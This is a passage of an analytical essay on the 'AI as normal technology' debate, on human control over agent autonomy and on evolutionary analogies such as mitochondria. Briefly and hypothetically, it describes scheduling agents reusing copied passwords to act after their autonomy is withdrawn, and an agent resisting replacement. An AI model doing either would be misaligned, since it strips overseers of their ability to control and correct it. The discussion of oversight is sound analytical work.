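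Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies despite their enormous effects. They oppose treating AI as something like a separate species. By calling AI normal, they mean to describe current systems, predict the foreseeable future and recommend how people should treat AI. Each of these needs its own evidence, because the description could be accurate even if the prediction is wrong, and the recommendation might be good advice in either case.

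One point in this view's favour is that the same model can be a chatbot that answers one question or an agent with access to a company's bank account, depending on the software around it and the permissions people give it. A bank decides whether a program may approve loans or only recommend them, and a regulator can require a person to sign each loan. An account of AI that considers only what the model can do leaves out these decisions.

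Shneiderman's distinction between automation and human control suggests how designers can also keep a very capable system in the role of a tool. An agent could receive a password that expires when its job ends, stop at that point instead of looking for more work, and ask a person before doing anything irreversible. These measures would not make it worse at the job, although waiting for an answer would slow it down.

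Competition can limit how freely people decide to grant a system autonomy. Suppose one bank lets a program approve loans in a minute. A rival that still has an employee review every application may lose customers until it does the same. Both banks would have chosen automation, but neither may have wanted a market in which no employee reviews a loan. People who grant autonomy also don't choose everything a system does with it. Cursor's coding agent, for example, issued invalid commands.

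*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's later companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, admits that opposing worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. It also criticises readers who moved towards their position because GPT-5 had disappointed them, since a single product is weak evidence about the long run. The same reasoning should apply to readers who move away because a later model impresses them.

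A fair test of this view would examine control as well as ability. A hospital that uses agents to schedule surgery could suspend them for a week as a drill. If the staff manage, the agents' autonomy is still the hospital's choice. If surgery stops because nobody remembers how to schedule it, the hospital has the right to withdraw that autonomy but no practical way to exercise that right. If the agents keep changing the schedule with passwords they copied earlier, their autonomy no longer depends on anyone's permission, and the view is false for that system.

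### What happened to the mitochondria

Licklider's model of partnership was the fig tree and its insect, which need each other but remain separate organisms. In some other biological partnerships, two organisms have become one. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in 2025 whether this could happen to humans and AI. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes the possible result as an integrated individual that natural selection acts on as a whole.

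To evolve as a single unit, humans and AI systems would need to do more than cooperate closely. Human–AI pairs would have to differ from one another, reproduce as pairs, and pass on their differences, and those differences would have to affect how many descendants they left. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) explains how this could happen without any change to human genes. Children already resemble their parents biologically. If each child also received a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices, the AI would be inherited as well.

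Current AI systems do not meet these conditions. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) describes them as persisting and changing through retraining, but not reproducing. They can still influence human evolution by changing the environment in which people live. Even if parents began to hand down their assistants, inheritance might be weak. A child could receive her mother's notes, but if the provider replaced the underlying model for all its customers, the child's model would be no more similar to her mother's than to a stranger's.

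The origin of complex cells shows how such a merger can make one part dependent. An ancient microbe, an archaeon, took in another, a bacterium, and the two came to reproduce as one. The archaeon gave rise to the cell's nucleus and the bacterium to the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. In a separate viewpoint article, Rainey (2023) explains that biologists can still trace this history by comparing nuclear genes with those of living archaea and mitochondrial genes with those of living bacteria. Mitochondria have lost most of their ancestor's genes and can no longer live independently.

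If AI followed this pattern, closer integration would make the tool less independent, because a partner can lose an ability that the other always supplies. The paralysed man's speech decoder is already a little like this, since it is useless without his brain signals. An assistant that learned to work with only one user's habits and records might similarly become excellent for her and useless to anyone else.

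But humans could also become the dependent part. Rainey points out that evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee that the lineage that began the merger will control it. If AI came to coordinate information and reproduction, people might become like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate. He suggests businesses could show an early form of this. A company could store its routines, training methods and decision rules in an AI system, then copy that system to start new branches with new employees. Competition would favour the systems that produced the most successful branches, and the companies might keep the employees who best followed the system's instructions.

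People could regain lost independence more easily than mitochondria could. A cell cannot easily recover genes its ancestors lost, but a pilot who has forgotten how to navigate by radio beacon can practise again, and her children can learn it from the beginning. Human dependence would last only if schools and employers also stopped teaching such skills, or if no one was left who could teach them. Whether to keep teaching them is a decision for institutions. According to a press release on Rainey and Hochberg's article, distributed by the Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, the outcome will depend more on societies and governments than on technology.

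Integrated parts do not always become less independent. In some dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, tumours spread from one animal to another. Rainey describes how each of these cancers began as cells in one animal's body, escaped its controls, and became a lineage that evolves by itself. These lineages outlived the animals they came from, though they still need other animals to live in. The biological comparison shows that integrated parts can either lose or gain independence, but not which is more likely for AI.

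A merged human–AI lineage would not necessarily have a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a human–AI pair would need to become one cognitive individual, even if natural selection already acted on it as one unit.

### Highly capable and still dependent

A system can be highly capable and completely dependent, as mitochondria are. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that leading models match or exceed human accuracy on many tests of reasoning, but deny that the models are agents. They also list what the models depend on, including text that people wrote, the labour of poorly paid workers who sort and label data, and large amounts of energy, all of which the models would still need if their test scores improved.

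People who seem to disagree about whether AI is independent may accept the same facts. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent no longer needs corrections from the staff. One observer calls it independent because it does the whole job alone, while another calls it dependent because the hospital assigned the job and pays for its electricity. The first is talking about task independence, and the second about goals and upkeep. They would have a real disagreement if only one of them expected the agent to resist replacement.

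They might also disagree about who has power over whom. The agent depends on the people who run the power station and the data centre, but that gives no control to the patient whose operation it postpones. Even the hospital has limited control if its staff can no longer plan a day's operations, because switching the agent off would mean cancelling surgery. If the enactivists are right, the agent has nothing to gain from the hospital's dependence, but the company that owns the agent can raise the price.
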